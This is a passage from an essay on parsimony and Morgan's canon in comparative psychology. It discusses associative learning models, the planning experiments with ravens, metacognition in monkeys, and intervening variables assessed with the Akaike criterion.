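This considerably weakens the evolutionary argument for higher explanations. The argument works best when the lower explanation involves a special mechanism that chimpanzees would have had to evolve separately, such as a new instinct. But most deflationary explanations appeal to general learning abilities that chimpanzees already had.

Frans de Waal has used an argument of this kind to defend a moderate anthropomorphism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the reasoning with empathy, citing a 1991 article by him. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. One might infer that their most recent common ancestor also comforted its young and felt empathy, and therefore that chimpanzees feel empathy too.

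This conclusion conflicts with the canon if comforting could result from a lower process. For instance, a chimpanzee might have learned that holding an infant stops it screaming. The conclusion also shows how two kinds of parsimony can conflict, since, as Halina explains, a hypothesis that needs fewer evolutionary changes may credit an animal with more cognitive processes.

Counting evolutionary changes doesn't always favour a shared origin. Scrub jays seem to remember what food they hid, where and when, and cuttlefish seem to remember similar things about what they have eaten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, their lineages separated over 550 million years ago. If most of the animals between them on the evolutionary tree turned out to lack this kind of memory, two separate origins would require far fewer changes than one origin followed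 by many losses.

### What a shared ancestor tells us

Sober examined the evolutionary argument in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005) and again in *Anthropomorphism, Parsimony, and Common Ancestry* (2012). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws on his work to distinguish making a hypothesis more plausible from making it plausible outright. That humans feel empathy makes it more likely that our common ancestor with chimpanzees did, and so that chimpanzees do, but it doesn't follow that either is probable.

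Some invented figures show why. Imagine 1,000 pairs of species like humans and chimpanzees, each pair with its own common ancestor, and 10% of those ancestors had *M*. Each descendant has an 80% chance of having *M* today if its ancestor had it, and a 10% chance of having evolved it independently if its ancestor lacked it.

| | Pairs | First species has *M* | Both species have *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
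| Ancestor had *M* | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Ancestor lacked *M* | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 73 |

Before we know anything about humans, the probability that chimpanzees have *M* is 17%. Once we learn that humans have it, we can ignore all but 170 of the pairs. In 73 of those, the other species has it too, so the probability rises to about 43%. The fact that humans have *M* is therefore evidence that chimpanzees have it, but it is still more likely than not that chimpanzees lack it.

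Let *r* be the probability that a species has *M* if its ancestor had it, and *g* the probability that it has *M* if its ancestor lacked it. If we aren't already certain about the ancestor, and the two lines evolved independently after they split, finding *M* in one species raises its probability in the other whenever *r* is greater than *g*. This is usually true of close relatives, such as humans and chimpanzees, which shared an ancestor only 6–8 million years ago, because inheriting a mechanism is easier than evolving it from scratch. For species that separated much earlier, such as jays and cuttlefish, *M* has had more time to appear or disappear, so *r* and *g* should be closer together and the evidence weaker.

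How far the probability rises depends on figures nobody knows. If *r* were 95%, *g* were only 1%, and 10% of ancestors had *M*, the probability for chimpanzees would be about 87%. But if *M* hardly ever evolves, we should also doubt that many ancestors had it. If only 1% of them did, the probability falls to about 47%.

Seeing chimpanzees choose suitable sticks or comfort their young raises the probability further only if chimpanzees with *M* are more likely to behave in these ways than chimpanzees without it.

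### Why should simplicity count as evidence?

We might like simple theories because they are easy to understand, but that is no reason to think they are true. Newton claimed in an unpublished manuscript that his principles of parsimony were justified because God had created the laws of nature. Epstein, as Steward quotes him, thought no definitive defence of the principle of parsimony was possible and assumed it.

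One form of parsimony does have a straightforward justification. John Stuart Mill said there is no point in explaining an event by *A* and *B* if *A* is enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a "razor of silence", because someone who accepts only *A* says nothing about *B*. Someone who uses a "razor of denial" instead concludes that *A* is true and *B* is false.

Staying silent about *B* is safe because *A* can't be less probable than *A* and *B* together, but denying *B* may not be. Suppose we are certain that our chimpanzee learns by association, and think there is a 60% chance that she also understands sticks. The probability that she does both is then 60%, and the probability that she learns by association but doesn't understand sticks is only 40%, so denying that she understands them would probably be a mistake. Mill's principle therefore can't justify the conservative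 canon, which requires denial and not just silence.

Sober has a more general answer, which he had defended by 1990 in *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor*. As Fitzpatrick describes it, his view is that when scientists seem to be right to rely on simplicity, something else usually justifies their reasoning. Suppose two students hand in essays with the same ten unusual spelling mistakes. Their teacher suspects copying because the matching mistakes would be an extraordinary coincidence if the students had worked independently, not because one source is simpler than two. If both students had instead written that two and two make four, one source would still be simpler, but she would have no reason to suspect copying.

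Dubova (2025) gives an example from medicine. It may be reasonable to assume at first that a new, untested drug has no beneficial effect. But we know that aspirin affects the body in ways that relieve pain, so it may be more reasonable to assume that it has several side effects than none. Assuming no effect is simpler in both cases, but whether it is sensible depends on what we already know about the drug.

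In his 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober tries to work out when parsimony is relevant, as Velasco explains in a review. Sober would accept, for example, that counting evolutionary changes can be informative, but this depends on how evolution works. If a trait evolves rarely and species usually keep it, a history with one origin is often more probable than a history with several. If the trait is easily gained and lost, the history with the fewest changes may well be wrong.

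### When parsimony claims conflict

The philosopher Mike Dacey applies Sober's approach to animal minds in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016). He argues that each kind of parsimony psychologists appeal to is hard to justify, and that psychologists have no systematic way of choosing between these kinds when they conflict. He proposes that we interpret a parsimony claim as a claim that one model is more plausible given background theory. If two claims conflict, we can then ask which is better supported by what we know.

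Someone might argue that the higher explanation of our chimpanzee's behaviour is simpler because it requires fewer assumptions about her past. On Dacey's view, we should ask how likely it is that she had enough practice to learn by association. If the keepers have raised her since birth and had never given her a stick before, such practice is very unlikely, which is a strong argument for understanding. That argument fails if they have a film of her trying sticks at random for three months.

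One might also argue that the lower explanation is simpler because it requires less brainpower of the animal. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* (2022) lists energetic demands, along with processes, structures and inputs, among the things Dacey finds that psychologists count. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should tend to remove energy-hungry machinery that brings no benefit. How much this matters depends on how much energy understanding would take for a chimpanzee and what else she could use that understanding for. An ability that takes a lot of energy may still be worth having if it helps her to crack nuts, catch termites and build nests.

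We can weigh these claims against each other once we have turned them into claims about plausibility. Suppose we thought the two explanations equally probable before considering either claim. If what we know of her history favours understanding by 6 to 1, and an independent argument about energy favours association by 2 to 1, then together they favour understanding by 3 to 1. We cannot do this calculation if we know only that one explanation has fewer assumptions and the other describes a process that uses less energy.

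*Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* uses a similar idea to rescue the canon. It defines one theory as more parsimonious than another if having less of some relevant feature gives us a reason to prefer it. Which features are relevant depends on the context, and we should judge conflicting claims by how well justified they are and how far the evidence leaves the question open. This avoids treating the lower explanation as a default. But if we need a reason to prefer the theory with fewer processes, we could give that reason without appealing to parsimony. Counting processes may help us find the reason, but if we then treat parsimony as a further reason to prefer the theory, we count the same evidence twice.

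Another worry about relying on background theory is that researchers may disagree about it as much as they disagree about the animal. A psychologist who thinks that understanding evolves easily and one who thinks it almost never evolves will draw different conclusions from the same family tree. Dacey's proposal won't settle their disagreement, but they will be arguing about evolution, which they can investigate, rather than about which explanation is simpler.

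The other worry is that we may have already used simplicity to choose the background theory. Hume argued that whenever we learn from experience, we assume that the future will resemble the past, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he could have called this an assumption of simplicity. So perhaps we can't eliminate simplicity from science completely. But we need Hume's assumption to conclude either that a chimpanzee understands sticks or that she has merely learned which ones work, so it gives us no reason to prefer the lower explanation.

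## Are associative explanations simpler than cognitive ones?

Psychologists appeal to association more often than to any other lower process, so whether lower explanations are simpler depends largely on how simple association is. Exact models of association let us see how much psychologists have to assume before they can explain any clever behaviour. Association sounds simple in informal descriptions, such as when the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares it to a footpath that gets firmer each time someone walks on it.

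### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known model in 1972. Its main idea is that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. Suppose a light comes on before food arrives. Let *V* be the strength of the link between the light and the food, or roughly how much food the animal expects when it sees the light. After each trial, *V* changes by

Δ*V* = *α* × (*λ* − *V*total)

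Here *λ* stands for the food that actually arrives, and *V*total is what all the signals present led the animal to expect, added together. The difference between them is the prediction error. The learning rate, *α*, is a number between 0 and 1. (Rescorla and Wagner used two rates, one for the signal and one for the outcome, but a single rate will do here.)

If *λ* is 10, *α* is 0.2 and the animal starts with no expectations, the error on the first trial is 10, so *V* rises by 2. On the second trial the error is 8, and *V* rises by 1.6 to 3.6. On the third the error is 6.4, and *V* rises by 1.28 to 4.88. The steps keep shrinking as *V* approaches 10. If the food then stops coming, *λ* becomes 0, so the error is negative and *V* falls.

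Now suppose the light has reached 10, and the experimenter starts sounding a noise along with it. Food still arrives, but the light already leads the animal to expect all of it. The error is 0, so the noise gains no strength, however often it comes before food. This effect is called blocking. The footpath picture wrongly predicts that the noise will gain strength, because the noise and the food have come together every time. Experimenters have found blocking in people, and *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) cites reports of it in insects, molluscs and flatworms.

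This theory is simple by almost any standard. It has one equation and very few adjustable numbers, and it correctly predicts something that common sense doesn't. If psychologists explained clever behaviour with this rule alone, they could reasonably claim that their explanation was the simpler one.

### What has to be added

Associative explanations can seldom rely on a learning rule alone. The rule predicts nothing without a learning history, meaning what the animal has encountered, how often and with what result. It also needs two additions before it can explain much of what interests people about animals.

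The first is stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to new things as one responds to similar old ones. The rule in its simplest form gives a chimpanzee no expectations about a stick she has never seen. The usual remedy is to treat a stick as a bundle of features, each with its own strength. If "long" and "stiff" have each acquired a strength of 4, a new stick with both features starts at 8, whatever its colour.

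This works well if the psychologist chooses the right features. "Long" isn't quite right, because a good stick has to be long enough for the distance. If we give the model the feature "long enough to reach the food", it will select good sticks in new situations, but only because we have assumed that the chimpanzee can already see which sticks will reach, which is a large part of what we wanted to explain.

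The second addition deals with actions that are rewarded only later. A raven gets nothing when it picks up a stone, even if the stone will later open a box of food, so under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, picking up the stone should lose whatever value it had. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, address this with chaining, in which something that regularly leads to a reward becomes rewarding itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

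Their model has two kinds of memory. One stores *v*, the value of doing something in the presence of a stimulus, such as taking the stone on seeing it. The other stores *w*, the learned value of the stimulus itself. Each action leads to a next stimulus, which may have an inborn value *u*, as food does, as well as a learned value. The updates are

Δ*v* = *α* × (*u*next + *w*next − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α* × (*u*next + *w*next − *w*)

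Without *w*, the first line is a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule for actions.

In the table, a bird takes a stone, comes to the box, uses the stone and gets food. The food is worth 6, the learning rate is 0.2 and both actions start at 1, as in Johan Lind's simulation of ravens. I assumed that the sight of the box starts with no value, and left out a small penalty that he attached to each action.

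| After trial | Using the stone | Sight of the box | Taking the stone | Taking the stone, without chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 5.16 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 0.17 |

On the first trial, taking the stone leads only to a box that has no value for the bird yet, so the stone's value drops. By the second trial the box has acquired some value, which begins to pass back to the stone. Without this chaining, the bird would gradually stop picking up stones.

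The enlarged model is still fairly simple, and Enquist and colleagues have written it down completely. Few people who say that an animal "understands" something have done the same for their own explanation. But the enlarged model is more complex than the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so a psychologist who relies on its explanatory power can't also claim the rule's simplicity.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

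Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens can plan for events they can't currently see, using tasks for which ravens have no natural predisposition. Some birds learned to open a box with a stone, some learned to trade a bottle cap to a human for food, and three of the five learned both. Later, in a different place, each bird chose from a tray containing the useful object and three useless ones, and could use its choice only after a delay.

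With a 15-minute delay, the birds chose and then used the stone in 78.6% of trials, and they picked the bottle cap 143 times out of 144. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in about 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap. Kabadayi and Osvath attached particular importance to the birds' first trials. There were eight, four with each object, and the bird picked the useful object in all of them. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that habit could not explain the results.

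If the birds had been choosing at random, the chance of eight correct picks would have been 1 in 65,536, but they had already been trained. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiments using the chaining model. He assumed at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the cap, and five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects. His simulated birds choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they sometimes choose an option with a lower value.

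A rough calculation shows how much the training matters. After eight trials, taking the stone has a value of 3.15, as in the table. Five unrewarded attempts reduce the value of taking a useless object from 1 to 0.33. A bird choosing among one stone and three such objects would then pick the stone about 85% of the time. After 35 trials, taking the cap has a value of nearly 6, and the bird would pick it about 99% of the time. It would therefore get all eight first choices right about 50% of the time. A perfect planner would always do so, so the first trials favour planning over chained association by no more than about 2 to 1.

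Kabadayi and Osvath also argued that if the object simply had a value of its own, a delay before the ravens could use it should have made no difference to their choices. In the third experiment, which had a delay, the tray also held a piece of food that the bird could eat at once. The ravens chose the stone or the cap over the food in about 73% of trials, although they always took the food when neither object was there. In the fourth experiment, they could use the object straight away, and they chose it every time.

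That is a good objection to a fixed value, but learned values change. Lind's simulated birds also did worse in the third experiment than in the fourth. With a delay, they have to choose the object twice, once from the tray and once when they can use it, and only the second choice leads directly to food, whereas every correct choice does without a delay. The simulated birds learned to pass up the immediate food too, because training had made the object more valuable to them. The Rescorla-Wagner rule alone failed badly here, because it predicted that the ravens would increasingly take the immediate food.

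Lind ran 500 simulated birds through the procedure, and they matched most of the main patterns, though they did worse with the stone than the real ravens did. He also simulated an earlier study in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later use. The fit was worst for that study's last experiment, in which the apes got a reward for bringing back the right tool but didn't have to use it. The real apes brought it back only 2 times out of 16, less often than the simulated ones. Lind says that a larger penalty for actions would reduce the gap. Perhaps it would, but a model is easier to fit if we can adjust its penalties after seeing the results.

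The simulation shows that the training in these experiments could have produced most of the behaviour that Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence of planning, though the ravens may still have been planning. Lind fitted his model to results he already had and tested no birds. He rightly concludes only that one cannot rule out an associative explanation. Hampton also denies that the experiments demonstrate planning, and asks for experiments designed to test the alternatives.

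Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by training a raven equally on the stone and the cap, then letting it see which task is coming before it chooses. If the two objects have equal value, chained association predicts no preference on the first trial, whereas a raven that plans should take the one it will need. However, the sight of the box might call up the stone by association, so the experimenters would have to make sure that the box had never been in view when the bird picked up a stone in training.

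### Unsure monkeys and stressed jays

Researchers face a similar problem with metacognition. In one experiment, people and rhesus monkeys judged whether displays were dense or sparse, and both used an escape response mostly when the display was hard to judge. The higher explanation is that the monkeys knew they were unsure. Carruthers thinks first-order processes could produce results like these.

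Suppose a monkey gets food worth 6 for a correct answer, a penalty worth −8 for a wrong one and 0 for escaping. It gets easy displays right 95% of the time, so answering them is worth 5.3 on average (0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 8). It gets the hardest displays right half the time, so answering those is worth −1 on average. If it learns these average values separately for each kind of display, it will answer the easy ones and escape from the hardest ones without considering how sure it is.

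This explanation depends on the monkey having received rewards and penalties for similar displays. Without that feedback, or on an unfamiliar kind of task, a monkey that relied on learned values should stop escaping at the right times, at least at first, while a monkey that could tell when it was unsure might keep escaping at the right times.

Memory is harder to explain by association. Suppose a monkey sees a picture and, after a delay, must decide whether to take a test on it while the screen shows no clues. Hard and easy trials look the same, so the monkey can't have learned to avoid the hard ones by sight. A defender of association could reply that a faint memory is itself a kind of stimulus, and that the monkey has learned not to take tests when it has one. But then the monkey's behaviour depends on how well it remembers, which is close to the higher explanation. The two explanations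 still differ on whether the monkey represents its memory as a memory or just responds to how strong it is. That difference is real, but the associative explanation has lost most of its original simplicity.

The stress explanation of why scrub jays move their food isn't associative. Van der Vaart's simulation assumed that stress makes a jay hide more food. Researchers can test this in real birds by checking whether a stressed jay hides more food even when no other jay is involved. If it doesn't, the explanation fails, however well the simulation fits the data. The mindreading explanation doesn't predict that stress alone will have this effect.

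The failure of the stress explanation would not automatically favour association either. Lind says his model cannot yet cover experiments with birds that specialise in storing food, because they probably depend on inherited specialisations and because hiding food and eating it involve different motivations. He suggests that the model could include motivation as an internal stimulus, which seems reasonable but would be another addition.

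### Where does association end?

Before we can say that associative explanations are simpler than cognitive ones, we need to be able to tell them apart. The dispute dates back to antiquity. In an ancient story, the philosopher Chrysippus's dog came to a fork with three roads, sniffed two of them and took the third without sniffing. It seemed to have reasoned that its quarry had taken one of the three roads, but neither of the first two. But a dog could also have learned from past hunts that when two roads have no scent, the third leads to the quarry.

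Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, describes a crisis in comparative psychology over this distinction. Researchers have to rule out "merely associative" explanations before anyone will accept a cognitive one, but they are increasingly unsure how to tell the two apart. He identifies two methods they use. Some classify models by their structure, counting a model as associative if it consists of links between nodes and as cognitive if it applies rules to propositions. Others test whether the animal can do tasks that mere association supposedly can't explain.

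In one such test, an animal learns that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. An animal that can work out the order will choose B. But a model made entirely of links might also choose B, if B picks up some value from appearing with A, which always wins. The model would then count as associative by the first method and cognitive by the second. Buckner says that a recent generation of models meets the existing criteria for both association and cognition. He thinks the distinction can survive, but only if researchers use each method to correct the other.

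Some of the confusion comes from the word "association". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers after Locke used it for a relation between ideas in conscious thought, and behaviourists used it for a link between a physical stimulus and a movement. More recent writers also apply it to connections between neurons. In this last sense, association may well explain thought in general, including the most abstract reasoning. It would then be odd to ask whether a chimpanzee associates or reasons, because it might reason through associations between its neurons.

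Even blocking, which psychologists often treat as a sign of association, doesn't always show whether learning is associative or cognitive. A person who knows that a light predicts a shock may reason that a noise added to the light provides no new information, and this inference would produce blocking. Heyes says most researchers accept that inference can produce effects like this in people, at least sometimes. But she adds that blocking also occurs in fast, unintentional learning, where people have no time to reflect.

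Fitzpatrick thinks psychologists have often taken the simplicity of association for granted. He cites Randy Gallistel, who has long argued that traditional associative models can't even explain the results of standard conditioning experiments, and that much richer models of information processing do better. If Gallistel is right, the default explanation in comparative psychology might not work in the simple laboratory cases it was designed for. Fitzpatrick thinks few people examine how well associative explanations work because researchers prefer them by default whenever the evidence is unclear.

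Associative theory has also grown more sophisticated. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, combines two recent ideas, that animals track how uncertain they are about an association and that they learn to predict long-term rewards. Animals could track uncertainty in this sense without thinking about their own minds. But if we count Gershman's theory as associative, we can no longer assume that we credit the monkeys with very little when we explain their behaviour associatively.

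Beckers and colleagues point out that "associative" is often shorthand for a class of models that vary in complexity. Each model may be clear, but together they can seem able to explain almost anything once the results are in. Daniel Hanus, whose argument they discuss, would prefer an associative explanation only if it precisely predicts the result. That requirement would discourage researchers from choosing whichever associative model happens to fit. But Beckers and colleagues rightly note that an explanation isn't false because someone thought of it late, and that researchers can adjust a cognitive explanation after the fact just as easily.

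Lind makes a different case for association, based on artificial intelligence. He asks why researchers who study animal behaviour think association is too weak to explain what ravens do, if associative models can beat human champions at chess and Go. His examples show that learning from rewards can achieve a lot. But the Go program he cites also used tree search, working through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. It is therefore weak evidence for what association can do without looking ahead, and the argument about the ravens is about looking ahead.

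The distinction is still useful. A raven that plans can imagine different outcomes and compare them, while Lind's model includes no such process. We can test for this clear difference without deciding whether either explanation is "associative". The 2025 survey suggests that many psychologists don't think Morgan's canon depends on the distinction.

### Rustling paper

Heyes rejects Morgan's canon, but her *Simple minds* defends associative learning. She criticises both "association-blindness", the failure to consider association at all, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that association is the better explanation whenever it fits the data.

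Her example of association-blindness is an otherwise excellent experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues. Six female chimpanzees took turns to pick a piece of plastic pipe from a bucket. If a chimpanzee picked one colour, she and a partner next door each got a slice of banana wrapped in paper. If she picked the other colour, only she got one. The chimpanzees picked the colour that rewarded both of them more often, but chose at random when nobody was next door. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to one another's welfare.

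Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees may just have liked the sound of the paper. Each had heard loud rustling immediately before eating banana, so the sound could have become rewarding in itself, like the click for the rabbit. Choosing the generous colour produced two lots of rustling, while the selfish colour produced only one. When no other chimpanzee was next door, there was no second rustle, so the chooser had no reason to prefer either colour.

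Heyes's explanation can be tested, though it sounds far-fetched. If the chimpanzees care about their partners, they might be more generous to relatives, friends or those who have recently done them a favour. If they only like rustling, the partner's identity shouldn't matter. Horner and colleagues had looked for such differences and found none, which Heyes counts as support for the associative explanation. The support is fairly weak because there were only six animals, and she admits that the measure may have been too insensitive. Chimpanzees could also care about all their partners equally, which would produce the same result.

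Heyes proposes a better test, in which the chimpanzee would hear rustling from next door but could see that her partner hadn't unwrapped anything or received any food. She should go on choosing the generous colour if she only likes the sound, but stop if she wants her partner to eat.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule exposes another weakness in the associative explanation. If the chimpanzee can tell her own rustling from her partner's, her own soon predicts the food completely, because it comes before every slice of banana she eats. The partner's rustling then predicts nothing extra, so blocking should leave it with little or no value. The explanation therefore works best if she doesn't distinguish the two sounds, or if pleasure in one carries over to the other. The experimenters could check this by playing her recordings of both.

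Heyes says that an associative explanation may be simpler in some ways, such as needing fewer kinds of process or fewer evolutionary changes, and less simple in others. It may require many repetitions of a process and a lot of memory, and it is usually harder to think of and follow than an explanation in terms of what the animal "understands". This difficulty may help to explain association-blindness, but it is no reason to think the associative explanation is false.

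### If association is everywhere

The best remaining argument for starting with association is that associative learning is so common. Heyes cites a 1982 survey by Euan Macphail that applied strict criteria and still found it in every major group of vertebrates, including sharks, newts, crocodiles and mynah birds. Buckner mentions evidence of conditioning even in rat spinal cords surgically disconnected from the brain. According to Fitzpatrick, Sara Shettleworth argues that the canon makes sense because it favours processes known to be widespread over ones that are probably much rarer.

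"This species can learn by association" and "association produced this behaviour" are different claims. Every student can guess, so guessing is the most widespread way of answering multiple-choice questions. But if a student answers twenty four-option questions correctly, we don't conclude that she guessed, because the fact that guessing is common doesn't outweigh how extremely unlikely it is to produce her score.

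For association to have produced a behaviour, the animal must be able to learn by association, must have had the necessary experience, and must have acted on what it learned rather than on something else. The evidence from sharks and newts concerns only the first condition. The explanation also can't be more probable than the second. If there is only a 5% chance that a chimpanzee has had enough practice with sticks to learn which ones work, the probability that she chose a particular stick because of such practice is at most 5%, even if every chimpanzee can learn by association.

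This consideration favours association in the ravens' case. We know they had the necessary experience because the experimenters gave it to them, including 35 rewarded exchanges of bottle caps. In general, the more an animal has practised a behaviour for rewards, the more seriously we should take an associative explanation of it.

As for the third requirement, it would help to know how often association is responsible for the kind of behaviour in question. If psychologists had thoroughly investigated twenty clever tricks in some species and found association behind sixteen of them, it would be reasonable to start with a probability of about 80% that association explains the next one. But if they had credited association with ten of the sixteen only because the evidence was unclear, they would know of just six cases of association and four of something else, which gives 60%. Fitzpatrick reports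 Meketa's point that it isn't clear how much of animal behaviour associative learning explains. So anyone who cites the success of associative explanations as a reason to presume them should check how many were accepted only because the evidence was unclear.

Higher processes might also be expected to be rare for evolutionary reasons, since they may add little to what association already does and may need large brains that use a lot of energy. Heyes accepts both points but says they favour association only for some behaviour in some species. In a species with a large brain and a complicated social life, or one closely related to humans, the same considerations may favour a higher process. Carruthers's argument that metacognition is rare has the same limitation.

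But finding a higher process in a species doesn't rule out association either. People can reason, yet Heyes describes evidence that association still shapes much of what they do, including how they judge causes and use advice. In one study, how well people learned associations helped to predict their intelligence test scores, even after allowing for memory and speed of thought. So even if chimpanzees do care about their neighbours, they might still have picked the generous colour because they liked the sound of paper.

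The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests a targeted use of the canon, in which researchers who know that a species learns by association rule out that explanation of its behaviour before inferring something more sophisticated. This is good advice about which controls to include in an experiment, and it applies to nearly every animal that psychologists study. But the result of a good control can count against association as well as for it. Without such a control, knowing that a species can learn by association gives researchers little reason to conclude that an animal learned the behaviour that way, unless they also know that it had the right experience.

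## Can attributing a mental state make a model simpler?

Crediting an animal with a mental state can make an explanation simpler, even though it adds something to the explanation, because one state can replace many separate links between what happens to the animal and what it does. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable because it comes between several inputs and several outputs.

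A rat might become thirsty because it has gone a day without water, eaten dry food or received an injection of salt solution. Each of these might make it drink more, press a lever more often for water and tolerate more bitter quinine in its water. To explain this without mentioning thirst, a psychologist has to link each of the three inputs to each of the three outputs, which takes nine links. If she links the inputs to thirst and thirst to the outputs, she needs only six.

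With *n* inputs and *m* outputs, she needs *n* × *m* direct links, or *n* + *m* links through one state.

| Inputs | Outputs | Direct links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |

By this count, including thirst in the model does not reduce the number of links when there are two inputs and two outputs. When there is only one output, it adds a link, however many inputs there are.

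### What one state rules out

The model with thirst has fewer links because it allows fewer patterns of behaviour. Suppose that dry food adds 1 unit of thirst and the salt injection adds 3, and each unit of thirst makes a rat drink 4 more millilitres and press the lever 5 more times. Dry food then adds 4 millilitres and 5 presses, while salt adds 12 millilitres and 15 presses. Whatever numbers we chose, the ratio of salt's effect to dry food's would have to be the same for drinking as for lever pressing.

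The direct model has no such restriction. If salt had three times the effect of dry food on lever-pressing but the same effect on drinking, the direct model could fit the results and this model of thirst couldn't. This could happen if dry food made a rat's mouth uncomfortable, so that the rat drank readily but wouldn't work much for water. We would then need to add a second state, or a direct link from dry food to drinking, and the thirst model would lose some of its advantage in simplicity.

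(The unit of thirst is arbitrary. If we double the numbers on all the links into thirst and halve the numbers on all the links out of it, the predictions stay the same. So the six links really contain only five numbers that we can adjust independently, and on this stricter count thirst already saves one at two by two.)

A psychologist can also look for an intervening variable by recording two outputs in the same animals. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) contrasts a causal chain, in which a stimulus leads through some state to one response, with a causal fork, in which the state leads to two. Data on how often the stimulus produces the response can't show whether there is a state in the middle of a chain, but similar data on both responses may show whether there is one in a fork.

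For example, suppose 60% of rats become thirsty after a day without water. A thirsty rat has a 90% chance of drinking and, independently, a 90% chance of pressing the lever. For a rat that isn't thirsty, each chance is 10%. Then 58% of the rats will drink, 58% will press, and 49% will do both. If going without water instead affected drinking and pressing through two unconnected routes, and 58% still did each, only about 34% would do both.

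A result near 49% would therefore favour a shared state, but it wouldn't show that the state is thirst, since some of the rats might have been ill and done little of anything. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober had already proposed a procedure for testing models with and without intervening variables. He applied it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind (another name for mindreading).

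### The Akaike criterion

Real measurements never fit a restrictive model exactly, so we need to know how much worse a simpler model may fit before we should abandon it. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed an answer in the 1970s. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, gives each model the score

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *L* is the probability the model gives to the data when those parameters are set to their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober writes the criterion as ln *L* − *k*, which ranks models the same way, except that a higher score is better.

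Sober introduces the criterion with made-up figures on lung cancer, from four groups of 1,000 people. Cancer develops in 50 of those who smoke and have been exposed to asbestos, 30 of those who only smoke, 20 of those exposed only to asbestos and 3 of the rest. One model has three parameters, for the baseline risk, the effect of smoking and the effect of asbestos. If we add up the effects, we expect 47 cases among people with both risks. Another model has a fourth parameter for the interaction between smoking and asbestos, so it can match all four figures exactly. But the exact fit raises ln *L* by less than 0.1, and an extra parameter has to raise it by more than 1 to improve the AIC score, so the three-parameter model scores better.

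If we count one parameter for each link in the rat example, the direct model scores 18 − 2 ln *L* and the thirst model 12 − 2 ln *L*. The direct model gets the lower score only if its ln *L* is higher by more than 3, which means it makes the data more than about 20 times as probable. If ln *L* is −50 for the thirst model and −48 for the direct model, the scores are 112 and 114, so the thirst model does better. If the direct model's ln *L* is −46 instead, its score is 110 and it does better. On the stricter count of five parameters for the thirst model, the direct model's ln *L* must be higher by more than 4.

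AIC penalises parameters in order to estimate how accurately a model will predict, not to reward elegance. When we fit a model to a sample, we adjust its parameters partly to real effects and partly to accidents of that sample, which a new sample won't repeat. Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, that a fitted model's ln *L* overestimates how well it will do on new data of the same kind by about one unit per parameter on average, and the penalty corrects for this.

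That is a good reason to care about simplicity, but not a reason to think the simpler model is true. Sober points out that we can sometimes expect a model we know to be false to predict better than one we know to be true. Two breeds of dog almost certainly differ a little in average weight. If we have weighed only three dogs of each breed, we may still predict the next dog's weight better by assuming the breeds are the same, because six dogs give a steadier average than three.

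So if the thirst model wins, we should expect it to predict well, but we can't conclude that rats have a state of thirst. Its score would be the same if we relabelled the state "concentration of the blood" or left it unnamed. Psychologists have sometimes confused these two claims. In 1948 MacCorquodale and Meehl noted that the learning theorist Clark Hull treated "symbolic constructs, intervening variables, or hypothetical entities" as roughly equivalent terms, although a symbol is something the psychologist writes down and an entity is something in the rat. To show that the state exists, we would need other evidence, such as changing the state directly and seeing all three outputs change together.

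The difference between predicting well and being true gives us no reason to call mental states fictions. Sober says we can treat a model of lung cancer as just a useful tool for prediction without doubting that smoking, asbestos and cancer are real. The same is true of models that include beliefs and desires.

### Seeing as an intervening variable

In the thirst example, a psychologist posits a state in a rat, whereas in mindreading one animal posits a state in another. A chimpanzee who thinks her rival has seen a banana uses his seeing it as an intervening variable to predict what he will do. Sceptics reply that she might be a behaviour-reader, who predicts what he will do from what she can observe, such as where he is facing, without thinking about what he sees.

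The psychologist Andrew Whiten discussed how to tell mind-reading from behaviour-reading in a 1996 chapter, *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* (2003), Whiten conceded that some behavioural explanation can replace the mentalistic one at every level of complexity. For simple social behaviour, the behavioural explanation is also more economical. But as the network of cues and responses grows, it becomes more economical to represent the network by means of mental states.

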